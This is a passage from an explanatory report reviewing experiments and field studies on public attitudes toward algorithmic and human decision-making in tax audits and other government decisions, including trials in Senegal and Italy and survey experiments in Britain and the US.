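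People's trust in the administration and opinions about AI also mattered more than the procedure, and explained most of the variation in their answers. The researchers call the larger sample representative of the Flemish population but also list it as a convenience sample, drawn from a database of 100,000 participants, so the ideal shares may not accurately reflect Flemish opinion. This matters less for the comparison between versions, provided participants were randomly assigned to them.

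The experiment provides little evidence about overrides. Its description said auditors could add people to the list but did not mention removing anyone, which is what a guilty taxpayer would pay them to do. The experiment also had no version in which the AI chose all 100, so respondents who preferred the version with 80 AI choices may have liked it partly because auditors could still use the other 20 for cases the software might miss.

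In another experiment, on tax audit decisions, *In AI we trust?* (Ingrams, Kaufmann and Jacobs, 2021) found that people associated an AI-led decision with less red tape than a human one but considered it less trustworthy. This may help explain why the general verdict is so mixed. A tax authority that uses AI could make its decisions feel less bureaucratic but lose some trust.

### More trust and less control in Britain

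Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how the use of AI in tax offices and elsewhere changes people's view of the government. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, whom they recruited online to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read one description about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about bail.

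For each subject, each person read one of five versions of a description, assigned at random. In the first version of the tax description, officials check returns by hand, which is slow and tedious and sometimes leads to mistakes. In the second, an AI system checks every return in seconds, spots misplaced decimal points and gets refunds out faster at lower cost. The other three repeat these benefits and add a serious problem.

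| Version of the tax description | Average perceived loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Officials check returns by hand | 4.14 |
| AI checks returns, with benefits only | 4.50 |
| The authority has lost the staff and skills to work without AI | 5.43 |
| Officials sign the AI's decisions without checking them, and taxpayers struggle to contest them | 5.36 |
| Nobody outside the manufacturer can find out how the AI decides | 5.43 |

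The figures average the answers about tax, welfare and bail, so they are not a measure of opinion on tax alone, although Wuttke and colleagues report that the effects were similar for all three. (The 4.50 is arithmetic, from the reported rise of 0.36.)

With the beneficial AI, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people felt they had less control over the government. They also seemed to want a limited amount of AI. When officials did the work, 45% of respondents wanted the state to use more AI, but when AI was already doing it well, only 23% wanted more.

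The rise in trust is weaker evidence for automation than it first appears. The version with officials emphasizes delays and careless mistakes, while the version with AI describes quick refunds and savings. One of the two statements used to measure trust was about the government making "quick and good decisions", so people who had just read about faster refunds had an obvious reason to agree. A version in which well-staffed officials paid refunds equally fast might have raised trust just as much. The software in the tax description also checks for mistakes and implausible entries, and nobody in the description is accused of fraud.

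The fourth version is the most relevant to human oversight. Officially, an auditor must sign every tax assessment. But after large staff cuts, the remaining officials have so many AI decisions to check that they accept most of them unread, and the human is, in the description's words, "a mere rubber stamp". The AI also reviews any objection first. Taxpayers can get a human review only by going to court, which is slow and expensive, so few errors are corrected.

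Trust in government was lower than in the version with officials, even though respondents had also read about the faster refunds and lower costs. In the three versions with a problem, between 66% and 71% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI. A law that requires a signature but no real examination might therefore reassure people only until they learn how it works in practice.

It is not clear which part of the story upset participants, because the paragraph they read combines the empty signature with staff cuts, automated handling of objections and costly lawsuits, and ends by calling the result a dehumanised bureaucracy. Wuttke and colleagues did not test a version in which the AI openly decided alone and taxpayers could easily get a human to hear their objections. If people had accepted that version, it would suggest that they care more about being able to appeal to a human than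 about having a human review the initial decision.

The result for the fifth version appears to conflict with the Belgian results. Decuypere and Van de Vijver told some respondents that the tax administration kept the AI's data secret, and this had no effect on how fair they considered the procedure. In the British experiment, secrecy came with a sharp fall in trust. But the British respondents also read that critics feared the software might go easier on wealthy taxpayers, and that nobody could check accusations that it favoured some groups. People may not mind a secret selection rule much until they have a reason to think it is unfair. If so, public support for unsupervised software could disappear quickly after a scandal, when the authority would most need to show outsiders that the system was fair.

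None of the German, Belgian and British studies varied how honest the officials were, so they cannot show whether fear of bribery makes people want no human involved at all. A simple experiment could test this directly. Half the respondents would read that inspectors had caught officials taking money to drop flags, and the other half would read that inspectors had looked for such cases and found none. Everyone would then choose between software that selects the audits alone, an official who can drop flags freely, and an official who must record a reason that inspectors check. If fear of bribery makes people want no human at all, the first group should choose the software more often. If that group chooses the official whose reasons inspectors check, they want honest officials more than they want automation.

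## What the public wants in other decisions

Outside tax, researchers have tested what people want when the official may be biased. They have also varied the kind of decision, the machine's price and accuracy, and how much work is left to the official.

### When the official may be biased

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. An experienced manager would use personal judgement to decide whether to hire them at one company, and an AI program would decide from large amounts of data at the other. Participants rated the AI as more impartial, with an average of +4.2 on a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), but 76.7% of them preferred the manager.

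Participants thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One complained that "the machine doesn’t take into account my charm". Some people seem to want a human to decide because a human is less impartial and they expect to benefit from that.

In a second experiment, 369 people chose between a human and an AI for four decisions: a job, a layoff, a university place and a loan. This time the human preferred applicants with certain characteristics, such as a particular race, gender, age or social class, which the AI ignored. Participants' choices changed a great deal depending on what they knew about the human's bias.

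| The human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would probably help the participant | 63% | 37% |
| Might help or harm the participant | 37% | 63% |
| Would probably harm the participant | 19% | 81% |

The researchers asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan, so the first and last rows largely show self-interest. The middle row is better evidence that people value impartiality, although some may have disliked the gamble. The researchers also told participants that the AI was guaranteed to be impartial, which no tax authority can honestly promise.

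The third experiment left participants to imagine any prejudice themselves. It asked 318 people to picture themselves as shop managers applying for a job at a department store. Half were told that others in the industry respected their current job, and half that others looked down on it. An AI interviewer was preferred to the store's manager by 19.3% of the first group and 41.4% of the second. The prospect of prejudice doubled support for the AI, but it remained the minority choice. Claudy and colleagues conclude that preferences reverse when people have human bias in mind, but this happened only in the second experiment, where the researchers had told participants about the bias.

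Taxpayers who vaguely suspect officials are more like the participants in the third experiment, while taxpayers who have just read about arrests at the tax office are more like those in the second. If taxpayers choose as the participants did, people with a cousin at the tax office will want an official to decide, and will support human oversight for reasons unrelated to fairness.

### A choice with money at stake

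In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) paid participants according to the decision they received. They recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Most earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task that took effort, and a puzzle that took talent. The researchers then paired them up and let each one choose who would redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, a random draw determined whose choice counted.

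The available human decision-maker was another participant with no stake in the result, told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm imitated the choices of 506 people the researchers had surveyed in Britain and Germany. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76% of those surveyed had left the tokens alone, so the algorithm left them alone with the same probability.

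To introduce a possible bias, the researchers had asked everyone at the start which of two paintings they preferred. In one version of the experiment, participants and the human decision maker could see each other's choice. Earlier research had found that even such a trivial similarity can lead people to favour their own group.

| What participants knew | Share of choices for the algorithm |
|---|---|
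| Nothing about anyone's painting | 63.3% |
| The human shared their taste but not their partner's | 63.4% |
| The human had no reason to favour either of them | 63.5% |
| The human shared their partner's taste but not theirs | 64.6% |

A clear majority chose the algorithm, and the risk of discrimination did not affect what participants chose. They had noticed the risk, since those who could see the paintings rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point less fair on a seven-point scale.

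This is a weak test of the argument about corrupt officials. A shared taste in paintings gives people little reason to cheat someone, the human gained nothing by cheating, and the humans in the experiment did not favour their own group. The sample could reliably detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one. The experiment does show that people may choose an algorithm for reasons other than fear of bias. Participants may have preferred the pooled opinion of hundreds of people to that of one stranger, although those who disliked risk were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm.

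After seeing the results, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's, even after the researchers adjusted for who had gained and lost. Inconsistency had a much larger effect, lowering fairness ratings by about 1.4 points when a decision followed no recognisable principle. One such decision would be to share out what someone had earned through effort but let her keep what she had won on a coin toss. People objected equally whether a human or the algorithm had made the decision. But 13% of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans', because the algorithm drew a separate answer for each kind of token. An algorithm that imitates many people can therefore be less consistent than one person, although people usually assume that consistency is a machine's main advantage.

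### Distrust of particular officials

People's opinion of a machine also depends on which official it would replace. In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) apply the theory that citizens view a public service more favourably when its staff share their background to red-light cameras. *Humans or Machines*, a conference paper on the same subject, describes a mock local news story about a city where drivers keep running the red light at a dangerous intersection. According to *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), Black participants in Miller and Keiser's experiment preferred cameras to a police officer after they saw a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers.

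This is closer to the tax argument than a shared taste in paintings is, because participants had a reason from everyday life to expect unfair treatment. But it doesn't show that they wanted no human involved. If the racial make-up of the police force caused the preference, hiring more Black officers might reduce it.

People may also overestimate how fair the machine is. Rutgers University's *red light camera* page describes a study suggesting that more people would support speed cameras if authorities presented them as a way to reduce racial profiling. Yet Streetsblog's *Support for camera enforcement increases when put in racial justice context* (2022) describes a Chicago investigation that found 38% of speed camera tickets went to residents of mostly Black postal areas, which are home to 27% of the city's population, even though the cameras were not concentrated there. Cameras don't select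 drivers by race, but road design and traffic can still lead to some groups getting a disproportionate share of tickets. Tax software could have the same problem.

Concern about inequality seems to have a similar effect to distrust of the police. Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, studied medical decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic, when poorer and Black patients had reason to worry about unequal care. They found that the threat of inequality made people more favourable to algorithms. Wu (2025), in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, reports seven experiments with a total of 961 people, in fields including healthcare and recruitment. People who blamed inequality on external causes were more inclined to let an algorithm decide. However, a greater preference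 for algorithms does not mean that most people prefer them, and people who think society is unfair do not necessarily think that officials take bribes.

People who agree that algorithms should be fair may still disagree about what fairness requires. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that Americans of every political leaning approved of fair algorithms and condemned "discriminatory" ones, which favour historically privileged groups. They disagreed about "affirmative" algorithms, which favour disadvantaged groups. In hiring, liberals rated affirmative algorithms as highly as fair ones, while conservatives considered them as unfair as discriminatory ones. A government that replaces distrusted officials with software therefore has to decide publicly whether to favour disadvantaged groups, a question that individual officials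 may have been quietly deciding for themselves.

### Stakes and accusations

*Worse Than Human?*, by Bambauer and Risch, surveyed 3,971 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent considered one of four imaginary decisions. The survey randomly assigned that decision to a human or an algorithm, described what each offered, and then let the respondent switch. Overall, 52.2% ended up with the algorithm.

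| Decision | Probability of choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| A bank loan | 58.4% |
| A coffee shop gift card | 56.4% |
| A place in a trial of a promising treatment for the respondent's illness | 50.3% |
| A disputed traffic fine | 44.0% |

Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise, but their figures fit this only loosely. A loan matters far more than a gift card, yet people were at least as willing to leave it to an algorithm. They were also more willing to let an algorithm decide about treatment for their own illness than about a fine of a few hundred dollars. In a pilot survey, there was no statistically significant difference between answers about a criminal prosecution and answers about a traffic fine, although a prosecution is much more serious.

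An alternative explanation is that the fine was the only one of the four decisions that accused the respondent of anything. In the story, a police officer has ticketed her for failing to stop completely at a stop sign, and she believes she slowed down as much as most drivers do. Either a judge or a program will decide from the file. People may want a human to judge their conduct, however little money is involved, as the argument from dignity would predict. One scenario cannot establish this, because the fine was also the only case in which the respondent could lose money instead of missing out on a benefit.

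Earlier research does not settle how the stakes of a decision affect people's views of automation. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Araujo and colleagues (2020) compared decisions such as a parking fine and a criminal charge, and found that people considered algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. Nagtegaal's study of public employees suggests that the nature of the task matters more. The employees saw human decisions as fairer in complex tasks that are hard to put into numbers, and automated decisions as fairer in simple ones.

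### Price, speed and accuracy

The 52.2% figure is weak evidence of what Americans want, because Bambauer and Risch's survey sometimes made the algorithm cheaper or faster than the human but never made the human cheaper or faster. For the traffic fine, for example, respondents would pay either 250 dollars whoever decided, or 200 dollars with the algorithm and 300 with the judge.

| | Same speed | Algorithm faster |
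|---|---|---|
| **Same price** | 38% chose the algorithm | 47% |
| **Algorithm cheaper** | 57% | 66% |

The average of these four figures is 52%. With equal prices, equal speed and no information about errors, 65% of people wanted a human. When the algorithm was either cheaper or faster, 65% wanted the algorithm. If the survey had made the human cheaper as often as the algorithm, the overall result would probably have favoured the human. The study is therefore much better evidence of what changes people's minds than of whether they prefer humans or algorithms overall.

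Accuracy mattered too. When one decision maker often made mistakes and the other rarely did, at least 74% of respondents chose the more accurate one. But even when the algorithm made many errors and the human few, 17% chose the algorithm at the same price, and 34% chose it when it offered a better deal.

In a tax office, the savings from automation would go mainly to the government. A taxpayer might get a faster refund, but not a lower bill, for accepting a decision by software. The effect of price is therefore a poor guide to how taxpayers would react. The effect of accuracy should apply to taxpayers more readily, provided the tax authority publishes error rates that people believe.

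People's choices also depended heavily on which option the survey had randomly assigned them at the start. With price and speed equal, 48% chose the algorithm if they had started with it, compared with 28% if they had started with a human. This difference of 20 percentage points is larger than the one between the loan and the traffic fine. An authority that automates a decision and then asks the public about it will probably find more support than one that asks beforehand, even if people have learned nothing new about the software.

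### How much the official does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about degrees of human involvement instead of a choice between human and machine. They recruited 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them the same arrangement in three settings: the police deciding whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons, a school deciding whom to admit, and an immigration officer deciding where to place refugees so that they are likely to find work.

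A quarter of participants read that humans would decide alone. Another quarter read that an algorithm would assess each case but officials would always make their own analysis before deciding (high involvement). The third group read that officials would usually rely on the algorithm and only sometimes make their own analysis (low involvement). The last group read that the algorithm would decide and nobody could override it. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning any results.

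| Arrangement | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm with high human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm with low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

High human involvement scored best and full automation worst in every setting, though all the averages were above the midpoint of the scale. People therefore seem to find full automation less fair but still tolerable. Low human involvement scored about the same as humans alone overall, but significantly worse in school admissions.

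Both middle arrangements legally have a human in the loop, since an official makes the final decision. Going from an algorithm alone to an official who usually defers to it raised the average rating by 0.20 points, and going from there to an official who always examines the case raised it by another 0.36. People care more about the official examining the case than about the official having the formal power to decide, so a rule that guarantees only that power would give them what they value less.

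The police setting offers the most direct evidence on what people want when they distrust officials. Participants rated the officer alone lower than the humans in the other two settings, and no higher than the algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may have reduced trust, though they did not measure trust. Participants still rated an officer working with an algorithm as clearly fairer than either one alone, perhaps because each could correct the other. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach are right about trust, this is some of the best evidence that people can distrust officials without wanting full automation, though fear of bribery might change their preference.

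Participants also rated how accurate they expected each arrangement to be. They gave high involvement 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for humans alone and 4.8 for the algorithm alone. Expected accuracy explains a considerable part of the preference for high involvement, but the dislike of full automation remained when the researchers controlled for it.

The belief that human review reduces errors may well be mistaken, since the American bail judges and the Zurich students generally made an algorithm's results worse. If people support human review because they expect fewer errors, an authority that finds its reviewers adding errors has to choose between the review people prefer and the accuracy they hope it will bring. Publishing the reviewers' results might change that preference, but it would not satisfy people who object to full automation even when they expect it to be accurate.

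### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies found a majority for humans and others a majority for algorithms, partly because they asked different questions. Suppose 100 people would all most like an official and an algorithm to work together, but if they had to pick one, 60 would pick the algorithm and 40 the official. In a survey that offers only a human or a machine, 60% will choose the machine. In a survey that also offers the combination, everyone will choose to have a human involved. Both results are accurate, but only the second describes what these people want from a government that can choose how much oversight to have.

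Claudy and colleagues, Chugunova and Luhan, and Bambauer and Risch all made people choose between a human and an algorithm. The German tax survey also didn't include a supervised version of its best system. When researchers do offer an option in between, people tend to like it, as the Zurich students did.

The decision maker people choose is also not always the one whose decisions they rate as fairer. Chugunova and Luhan's participants mostly chose the algorithm but then rated human decisions as slightly fairer, as participants had in the German experiment on giving reasons. Their ratings were no different when they got the decision maker they had chosen. When people choose in advance, they may think about how a procedure works in general, but when they see a result, they may also think about how they were treated. Even if the public voted for software, taxpayers might therefore not accept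 its decisions.

Having money at stake may also affect whether people choose a human or an algorithm. The job applicants in Claudy and colleagues' first experiment risked nothing and mostly chose a human, while the students in Hamburg had earnings at stake and mostly chose the algorithm. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference to money. The students knew that their algorithm followed the views of several hundred people about what was fair, whereas the applicants knew only that the AI used a lot of data. Dividing a few euros between strangers is also very different from deciding who gets a job. A proper test would put the same decision to two groups and pay only one of them according to the result.

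Bambauer and Risch had an unplanned dispute of this kind with their own respondents. Their software denied payment to respondents who failed an attention check, and more than 20 of them wrote to ask a human to override it. They had lost only 50 cents, and people who had passed the check had no reason to write, so the messages don't show how common this wish is. But they fit the idea that people who accept an automated decision in advance may still want a person to hear their complaint when it goes against them. None of the four experiments with detailed results offered human review on request as an option.

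The experiments also involved biases that fall short of corruption, namely a shared taste in paintings, a preference for some demographic groups, and snobbery about shops. Bambauer and Risch surveyed Americans, as did Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, while Chugunova and Luhan recruited in Hamburg. Their results provide little evidence about people who expect to pay a bribe whenever they deal with an official. Such people might rate an officer working with an algorithm much lower.

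| Use | Preference found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing joint earnings | Algorithm, though people rate human decisions as slightly fairer | Moderate: real money, but a small group made up mostly of students |
| Hiring | Human, unless the human is known to be biased and the AI impartial | Moderate for the effect of bias, which appeared in two experiments; hypothetical choices |
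| School admissions | Humans, alone or with an algorithm they always check | Moderate: large sample, but no comparison with review on request |
| Police searches of an area | An officer who always makes his own analysis alongside an algorithm | Moderate: large sample, but no measure of trust in the police |
| Refugee placement | An official who always makes his own analysis alongside an algorithm | Moderate: same experiment as the police searches |
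| Red-light enforcement | Cameras, among Black participants who saw signs of an unrepresentative police force | Limited: specific to one group and one reason for distrust |
| Disputed traffic fines | Human, by a modest margin | Moderate: about 1,000 people, in a design that gave only the algorithm advantages |
| Bank loans and small prizes | Algorithm, by a modest margin | Weak: the margin may come from the algorithm's lower price and higher speed |
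| Places in a medical trial | Evenly divided | Weak, for the same reason |
| Medical decisions when people fear inequality | More support for algorithms than without that fear | Limited: shows a change in support, not a majority |

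## What happens when software selects tax audits

Taxpayers may like software that chooses audits without favouritism, but it also has to choose the right ones. IGC, an economic research centre, cites a survey by CATA, an association of tax administrators, which found that 80% of tax authorities had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so. In the OECD's inventory of tax technology, 48.5% of administrations report using AI. These figures cover any use of AI, so they do not show how many authorities let software decide whom to audit, or how well it decides.

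There is much less evidence on what happens when software selects tax audits. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment in Senegal. The IMF and the World Bank had long recommended risk-scoring algorithms for tax audits, but the researchers knew of no earlier evaluation of these algorithms.

### Half the audits in Senegal

Until 2018, inspectors in Senegal chose every audit themselves. They tended to avoid firms that had low turnover or had recently been audited, but they followed no formula. According to *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), this discretion lets inspectors use their experience, but they may also misjudge firms, favour them or take bribes.

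The researchers and the tax administration then divided the audit programme between selection methods. Inspectors first proposed their own cases. The researchers ranked the firms in each tax centre by a risk score and usually added as many firms from the top of the ranking as the inspectors had proposed. Each method supplied half the cases for full audits, in which a team visits the firm. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, a small share also came from a random draw. A committee then removed a few state-owned companies and some firms with a recent audit. In 2019 the programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres.

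The score combined ten warning signs. Four were discrepancies between a firm's return and other records. For example, a trader's score went up if the trader declared sales of 60 million CFA francs but customs had recorded 90 million in imports. The other six were anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. Discrepancies counted for more, because an odd margin may only mean a bad year or poor management. The score covered four years of returns and gave slightly more weight to the recent ones.

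The researchers decided against machine learning, in which software works out its own formula from past cases. Senegal had few digital records of past audits to learn from, and the researchers wanted inspectors to understand why a firm was on the list. An early machine-learning version had predicted past evasion about as well as the simpler score.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that tax audits selected by an algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those inspectors selected. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to conduct an audit if the algorithm had selected it.

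The size of the gap is uncertain because estimates have changed greatly between versions of the research. The 2022 paper, which used partial records, found that the two methods uncovered about the same amount of evasion relative to the firms' turnover. A later summary by Brockmeyer also reported similar amounts for both methods, and described the algorithm's audits as faster and less labour-intensive. Bachas and colleagues then put the shortfall at 89% before revising it to 47%. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 47%, and a World Bank team has confirmed that its code produces the published results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it cannot show that the audit records are complete.

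The versions agree that inspectors were less likely to conduct the audits the algorithm selected, and that the algorithm did not find more evasion overall. The 2022 paper reported one exception, in the office that handles lawyers, doctors and other professionals, where the algorithm's audits recovered more relative to turnover.

### Files that stayed closed

Inspectors knew which cases they had not chosen because their lists marked those cases "New methods". The head of the tax authority signed a guideline urging inspectors to work through their lists in a set order that alternated between their own choices and the algorithm's. The researchers could not enforce the guideline, and by the end of 2019 inspectors had carried out only some of the planned audits.

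Software chose about half the cases, but inspectors could still in effect override it. An inspector who disagreed with the algorithm could work on something else until the year ended, without giving a reason or striking the firm off the list.

Inspectors preferred large firms. The firms they selected declared 53% more turnover on average than those the algorithm selected, which partly explains why inspectors were more likely to start the audits they had chosen themselves. But in the 2022 analysis, they were less likely to start the algorithm's audits at almost every size of firm. Brockmeyer's later summary also concludes that the firms' recorded characteristics cannot explain the difference.

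An invented example shows how much files closed without an audit could matter. Suppose inspectors conduct 60 of every 100 audits they chose and 43 of every 100 the algorithm chose. If every audit found the same amount, the algorithm's list would bring in 28% less than the inspectors' list. If the 47% shortfall also counts the audits that never took place, the algorithm's completed audits would have found about 26% less on average than the inspectors' completed audits.

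Even that difference might not be due to the algorithm, because an inspector who expects to find nothing may search less thoroughly. The researchers could not legally change inspectors' pay to encourage equal effort. Their experiment therefore measured how a risk score performs when used by inspectors who may not want it, which is probably the situation most authorities introducing one would face. To test the score alone, an authority could assign each case to an inspector who had not selected it, without revealing whether the algorithm or another inspector had.

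### What the inspectors knew

The algorithm could check a return only against outside records, which were available from customs, state contracts and trading partners for about 28% of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with these records and less likely among firms without them.

Inspectors usually specialised in an industry or a district, so they could know things that no database recorded. For example, a furniture maker might buy timber and sell tables for cash. His return shows modest sales and a normal profit margin, and no customs record contradicts it, so his risk score is low. An inspector who sees three loaded lorries leave the yard every morning knows that the sales figure is too small. The inspector has the same advantage as the American bail judges who outperformed their algorithm by using facts it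 did not have.

Bachas and colleagues estimate that a more sophisticated algorithm, using machine learning, would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They consider the results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. For some desk audits, the researchers also gave inspectors the combined records or a list of the firm's three main warning signs. Inspectors became more likely to start these audits but did not recover significantly more tax.

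However, in *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied property tax, also in Senegal, and found that algorithms did better than officials. They attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge. The two results are compatible if a building is easier to judge than a firm's books. A house's size and location are visible, whereas a firm that evades tax hides the facts that a score would need.

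The property study also found that taxpayers who owed the same amount did not care whether an algorithm had made the decision. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore expect that governments could use algorithms to tax more people without a political backlash. However, people might object more to an algorithm that accused them of fraud, because a property valuation does not accuse the owner of anything.

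### Bribery after selection

In Senegal, corruption did not fall when software selected firms for tax audits. Software selection should reduce bribery if inspectors take bribes to leave firms off the audit list. Corruption most likely persisted because the same inspectors still carried out the audits, so they could skip a firm's audit or report that everything was in order.

Inspectors also continued to choose about half the audits. An inspector who wanted to extort money from an honest firm could still threaten to select it. Letting software choose only some of the audits may therefore leave this threat almost as strong as before, even if inspectors can protect some guilty firms less reliably.

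The result does not rule out that selection by software can reduce bribery. If few inspectors had been taking bribes for selection, there was little to reduce, and an authority that also changed who conducted the audits might see a larger effect. But the property tax study is consistent with the result, because it found that collusion with taxpayers did not explain why officials did worse than the algorithms. In these two experiments, what officials knew mattered more than bribery, although the argument for leaving officials out is based on the assumption that bribes explain their bad choices.

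### Replacing the worst audits in Italy

Software looks much better in an Italian study. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used tax returns and audit records for all of Italy's sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name. They estimated that replacing the 10% least promising audits with the same number chosen by a trained algorithm would have raised detected evasion by as much as 39%, and the evaded tax that people paid back by 29%.

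These are large gains from a small change. Suppose 100 audits find 100,000 euros in total and the ten worst find nothing. To raise the total to 139,000 euros, the ten replacements must find an average of 3,900 euros each, almost four times the original average of 1,000. The algorithm would have to be very good at spotting valuable cases that the authority had passed over.

It also had to learn from audits that people had chosen. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, the 2022 version of the study, calls this the selective labels problem. Suppose inspectors audit florists only after a tip-off, and 60 of the 100 they audit are cheating. Software trained on the returns and the results, but not the tip-offs, may predict that most florists cheat, even if only one in 20 does. It would then select florists nobody had complained about, and auditors would find very little cheating. Battaglini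 and colleagues developed a method to deal with this problem that doesn't require the tax authority to audit people at random.

| | Senegal | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Firms | Sole proprietors |
| What the software chose | About half the audit programme | Replacements for the 10% least promising audits |
| How it chose | A formula with weights set by the researchers | Machine learning from past audits |
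| Where the result comes from | Audits that inspectors had to carry out | Estimates based on past returns and audits |

The last row is probably the most important, because no Italian inspector had the chance to skip an audit the algorithm chose. In the invented example, if inspectors carried out only seven of the ten replacement audits, the gain would fall from 39% to about 27%. They might also search less thoroughly, as the Senegalese inspectors may have done.

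The Italian algorithm also had an easier test, because it only had to improve on the authority's worst audits, while the Senegalese one had to improve on the audits that inspectors most wanted to do. An inspector may be excellent at choosing his first 50 firms but poor at choosing the next 50. The Italian approach would leave him his best cases and replace his weaker choices, so an authority with good records could try it without losing its inspectors' knowledge.

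Italy also had much better records. Senegal had too few digital audit results to train an algorithm properly, and outside information on fewer than a third of its taxpayers. A government with similar gaps will probably get results closer to Senegal's, however advanced its software, until it collects better data. This weakens the case against letting officials choose audits, because countries with corrupt tax offices may also have poor records.

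### What the software looks for

Before software can rank taxpayers, somebody has to decide what it should predict. That choice may determine who gets audited, even though it can look technical. In this invented example, a tax authority compares a typical café with a typical consultancy.

| | Café | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Unpaid tax if it is wrong | €1,000 | €20,000 |
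| Expected unpaid tax | €600 | €4,000 |
| Cost of an audit | €300 | €2,500 |
| Expected unpaid tax per euro of audit cost | €2.00 | €1.60 |

The software selects the café if it looks for returns that are likely to be wrong, or for the most tax recovered per euro spent on audits. It selects the consultancy if it looks for the most unpaid tax.

Suppose that most café owners are immigrants and most consultants are not. Two of the three objectives would then send auditors mainly to immigrants, although the software has no information about anyone's origins and no official has looked at a name. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities' algorithm used nationality directly, so an inspector could find the problem by reading the list of inputs. In the café example, an inspector would find nothing wrong with the inputs and would have to compare who gets audited under each objective.

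The real studies involved similar choices. In Senegal, the researchers used their own judgement to set the weights, and low declared turnover raised a firm's score, whereas inspectors avoided such firms. The algorithm's audits therefore fell more heavily on smaller businesses, which could be seen as unfair to them or as a welcome change because they had rarely been audited. In Italy, the estimated gain was larger for detected evasion than for money recovered, so an authority that mainly wants to recover money might need a different audit list from one that wants to detect as much evasion as possible.

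Removing officials from selection keeps their personal prejudice out of that step. But people still set the software's objective, and it learns from audits people carried out.

### Automatic refunds in Denmark

Automation can also lead a tax authority to pay out money it does not owe. Denmark taxes dividends before they reach shareholders, and some foreign shareholders can claim part of the tax back. In the Danish dividend refund fraud, the tax authority paid about 12.1 billion kroner on 4,170 claims, largely automatically.

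The average claim was about 2.9 million kroner. If an official had spent a full working day on each one, checking them all would have taken about 19 years of one person's time, very little compared with the money lost. An authority that does not have the staff to examine every small refund could still examine the large ones.

Human review might not have been enough, though. An official who only checked that each form was complete would have approved any false claim with convincing paperwork. The useful check is whether anyone had withheld the tax that the claimant wanted back, and software can make that check too with reliable records.

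### Cheating when a machine checks

The Italian estimates come from returns that people had already filed, and the Senegalese researchers treated each firm's behaviour as fixed. Neither study shows whether people file more honest returns when they know software will choose the audits.

The laboratory experiment in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* isolates the effect of having a machine rather than a human check people's reports. Participants privately saw a random number and then reported a number, earning more for a higher one. If a check exposed a false report, the participant faced a substantial fine. A human checked some participants' reports, and a machine checked the others using the same procedure. The researchers also varied whether participants knew the rules of the check or faced a "black box".

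When the rules were clear, the amount people cheated did not differ significantly between the machine and the human. When the rules were unclear, people exaggerated by larger amounts with the machine than with the human, and by larger amounts than with a machine whose rules were clear. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* therefore gives an authority more reason to worry about using machines that people don't understand than about using machines at all.

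When it was unclear how the machine selected audits, fewer people cheated by a small amount. People tended instead to be completely honest or to claim the maximum. This can cost a tax authority more even if more people are honest, as an invented example with 100 taxpayers shows.

| Who checks, with unclear rules | Honest | Hide €1,000 | Hide €10,000 | Total hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 40 | 40 | 20 | €240,000 |
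| A machine | 55 | 10 | 35 | €360,000 |

With the software, 15 more taxpayers are honest, but hidden income is 50% higher. The loss might be smaller in practice, because large lies are often easier to find. Still, an authority that measured only the share of wrong returns would think its software had made people more honest.

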